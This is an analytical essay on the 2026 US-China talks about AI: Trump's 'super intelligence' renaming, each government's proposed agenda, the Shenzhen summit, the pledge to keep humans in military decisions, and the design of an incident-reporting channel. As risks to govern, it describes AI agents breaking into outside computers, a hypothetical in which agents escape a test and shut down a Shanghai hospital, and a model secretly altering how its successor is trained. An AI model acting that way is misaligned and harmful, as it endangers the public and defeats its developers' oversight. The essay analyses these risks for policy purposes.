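The 2026 talks grew out of trade negotiations. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) places the September discussions within consultations on the economy and trade. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led them, and AI then became part of an eight-point consensus that also covered tariffs, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. Agreeing on something about AI helped to stabilise the wider relationship, so both governments had a reason to do it even if they weren't very worried about AI.

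After Trump and Xi met in Washington, the White House published its account in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's foreign ministry published its own. The table follows the wording in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

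| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Warnings | A bilateral channel for SI incidents | A bilateral channel for AI incidents |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Name of the technology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | China "respects the US side's wording" (a separate statement) |

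The two governments' accounts match closely apart from the name. Neither government listed any particular risk or explained what would count as an incident. InfoCom, a Greek technology site, also reports that the White House gave no start date for the channel.

### Trump's new name for AI

Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call AI "super intelligence" in official communications, according to The Straits Times' *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI*. After meeting Xi, he wrote that artificial intelligence was "poorly and inaccurately named" and that the new name was more accurate and important. In that post, he gave no other reason and didn't claim the technology had reached a new level of capability.

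The American government's new term, "super intelligence", covers everything the old one did, including chatbots that draft emails. The renaming is therefore no evidence that the government expects superintelligence in the technical sense.

Trump also claimed that Xi seemed to like the name. China's foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this. It said that it attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording, and that all parties could discuss the matter and "seek consensus". That suggests they had not yet reached one, although the White House claimed that both sides had agreed on the term. Beijing was leaving Washington free to use its own term for the technology. Two days later the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, still called the forum the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important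 pathway' for global governance*.

Translation makes the new name more misleading. When Bessent said in November that he would discuss "SI" in Shenzhen, ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) used 超级智能, the ordinary Chinese term for superintelligence in the technical sense. The headline puts the term in quotation marks to attribute it to Bessent, but a reader who missed this could conclude that the two governments were about to negotiate over machines far more intelligent than people. The article describes the actual subjects as a channel for warnings and the testing of large models.

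### What each side wanted to discuss

Bessent has given the most specific American list of topics for discussion. In September he suggested the two countries could discuss how to respond to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. In a speech on 10 November, reported in ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he added methods for testing advanced models before release and ways to keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

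Most of this list would make sense to someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible. Terrorists could misuse a model that never improves itself, and OpenAI's agents had already broken into other organisations' computers. Uncontrollable agents come closest to the Western AI safety community's main fear. However, Bessent wanted to test models before release, which could be too late to catch RSI.

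The most detailed agenda on the Chinese side comes from Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster. Its post *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposes that the two countries first define a major risk and decide which kinds of model behaviour amount to serious loss of control (失控). They would then agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens if one side fails to report. The post also proposes giving China a full part in discussions of AI governance and hearing from more countries.

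The account attributes only the plan to discuss specifics in November to its sources in the negotiations, so the three proposals may be its own. But state media are unlikely to publish an agenda for talks with Washington if Beijing finds it unacceptable, so the proposals are fair evidence that Chinese negotiators could raise loss of control with the Americans.

Liu Chong of CICIR, the Ministry of State Security's think tank, has proposed that the two countries adopt shared terms for AI risks and graded responses to them, including a point at which developers should slow or halt training. This goes further than Bessent's list because it would cover work inside AI laboratories. To give an example that isn't Liu's, the two governments might agree that a company must stop if its model starts training a successor without human approval. The proposal is striking because the ministry's head describes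 AI mainly as a weapon for China's adversaries. But scholars at state think tanks can propose ideas that their government has not adopted, so it doesn't show that Beijing would accept a limit on its own laboratories.

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published a milder suggestion by the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026). *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* argued that the two countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Abiri's proposal is close to Bessent's interest in testing and has the same weakness if the danger comes before release.

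### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, alongside the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Trump told reporters that they had agreed to create "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) quotes him joking that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super". His public position had changed since September, when he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. He did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them.

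The joke is weak evidence of what Trump believes. During the same trip he called the technology "almost completely good" and opposed "any form of globalist regulation", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He may see no conflict between these remarks and the agreement, since an arrangement between two leaders isn't global regulation. But he had also just lost the midterm elections and wanted to present the trip as a success.

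China's record was much shorter. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) relays a single sentence on AI from the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's safety risks and always keep it under human control. He had used almost the same words about human control in July. The Global Times' summary doesn't mention guardrails, and "safety" could as easily be translated as "security", since the Chinese word *anquan* covers both.

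A topic's absence from such a record is poor evidence that Chinese officials aren't worried about it. Three days before the meeting, Washington tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in foreign data centres. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, but CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* points out that the Chinese record of the meeting did not mention chips. One analyst quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* thinks Chinese officials wanted to protect their relationship with Trump because they saw him as their best hope of stopping further controls. If they left chips out for that reason, they could have left RSI out for the same reason.

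Neither government put in writing the most specific commitment from Shenzhen. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Later in the interview, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he said the agreement covered any "major military operation". Under this narrower version, a drone could choose its own target in a small skirmish.

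A human could also be involved without having much control. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions people must make. By 28 November neither government had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The understanding is broader than the nuclear promise of 2024, but the evidence for it so far is an American official's account of a private conversation.

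On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would take place and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department responsible, according to the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, later reported that both sides had confirmed a session for 27 November and were preparing it through their trade negotiations. It is unclear whether that session took place or, if it did, what it achieved.

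### Shared belief or shared fear of accidents

A channel for AI incidents between the two governments can work without agreement about RSI, because both can see the danger of a mistaken retaliation whatever they think about superintelligence. Suppose an American company's agents escape from a test and shut down a hospital in Shanghai. Chinese officials would want to know at once whether this was an attack, and American officials would want to convince them that it wasn't. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher who considered a similar case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought it unclear how either government would reassure the other.

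They do need to agree on which incidents to report, and the analysts who spoke to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, suggested different answers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one such incident to be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes accidents and unexpected behaviour during AI research, as well as deliberate attacks.

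The hospital case would count under any of these definitions. If the agents had entered the hospital's network but done no damage, the case would fit Triolo's trigger but probably not Chan's. Only Sisson's definition clearly covers the case that matters most for RSI, in which a model secretly changes how its developer trains the next model without ever touching an outside network.

A government can also report only the incidents it knows about. Triolo thinks both countries would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents domestically, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. The US government's accord with its AI companies is voluntary, and China's compulsory reporting covers cybersecurity incidents, so a laboratory in either country might not disclose an internal failure. Even a government that learned of one might hesitate to share it, because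 the details could show a rival how advanced the model was. Triolo says that whether the channel survives periods of tension will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

Limits on training would be much harder to agree on than accident reporting. A government gives up almost nothing by reporting an accident that has already happened, but it loses time in a race if it pauses training. If both governments feared RSI, they might decide that a pause was worth the lost time, but that fear would not give either of them a reason to trust the other to stop.

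Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work at the US National Security Council, says the talks are limited because America is ahead in the race but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. He thinks the relationship may not support much more than the modest September results. Chan also considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He attributes Trump's willingness to talk at all to confidence in the American lead. If Chan is right, a strong new Chinese model could make Trump less willing to talk, even if it also made him more afraid of AI.

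Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University suggests starting with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Yuyuan Tantian makes a more practical case for exchanging information, arguing that nobody can work out how the risks develop without a collection of reported cases. A record of real incidents could therefore bring the two governments' beliefs closer, but they would learn little about RSI from it unless it included failures inside laboratories.
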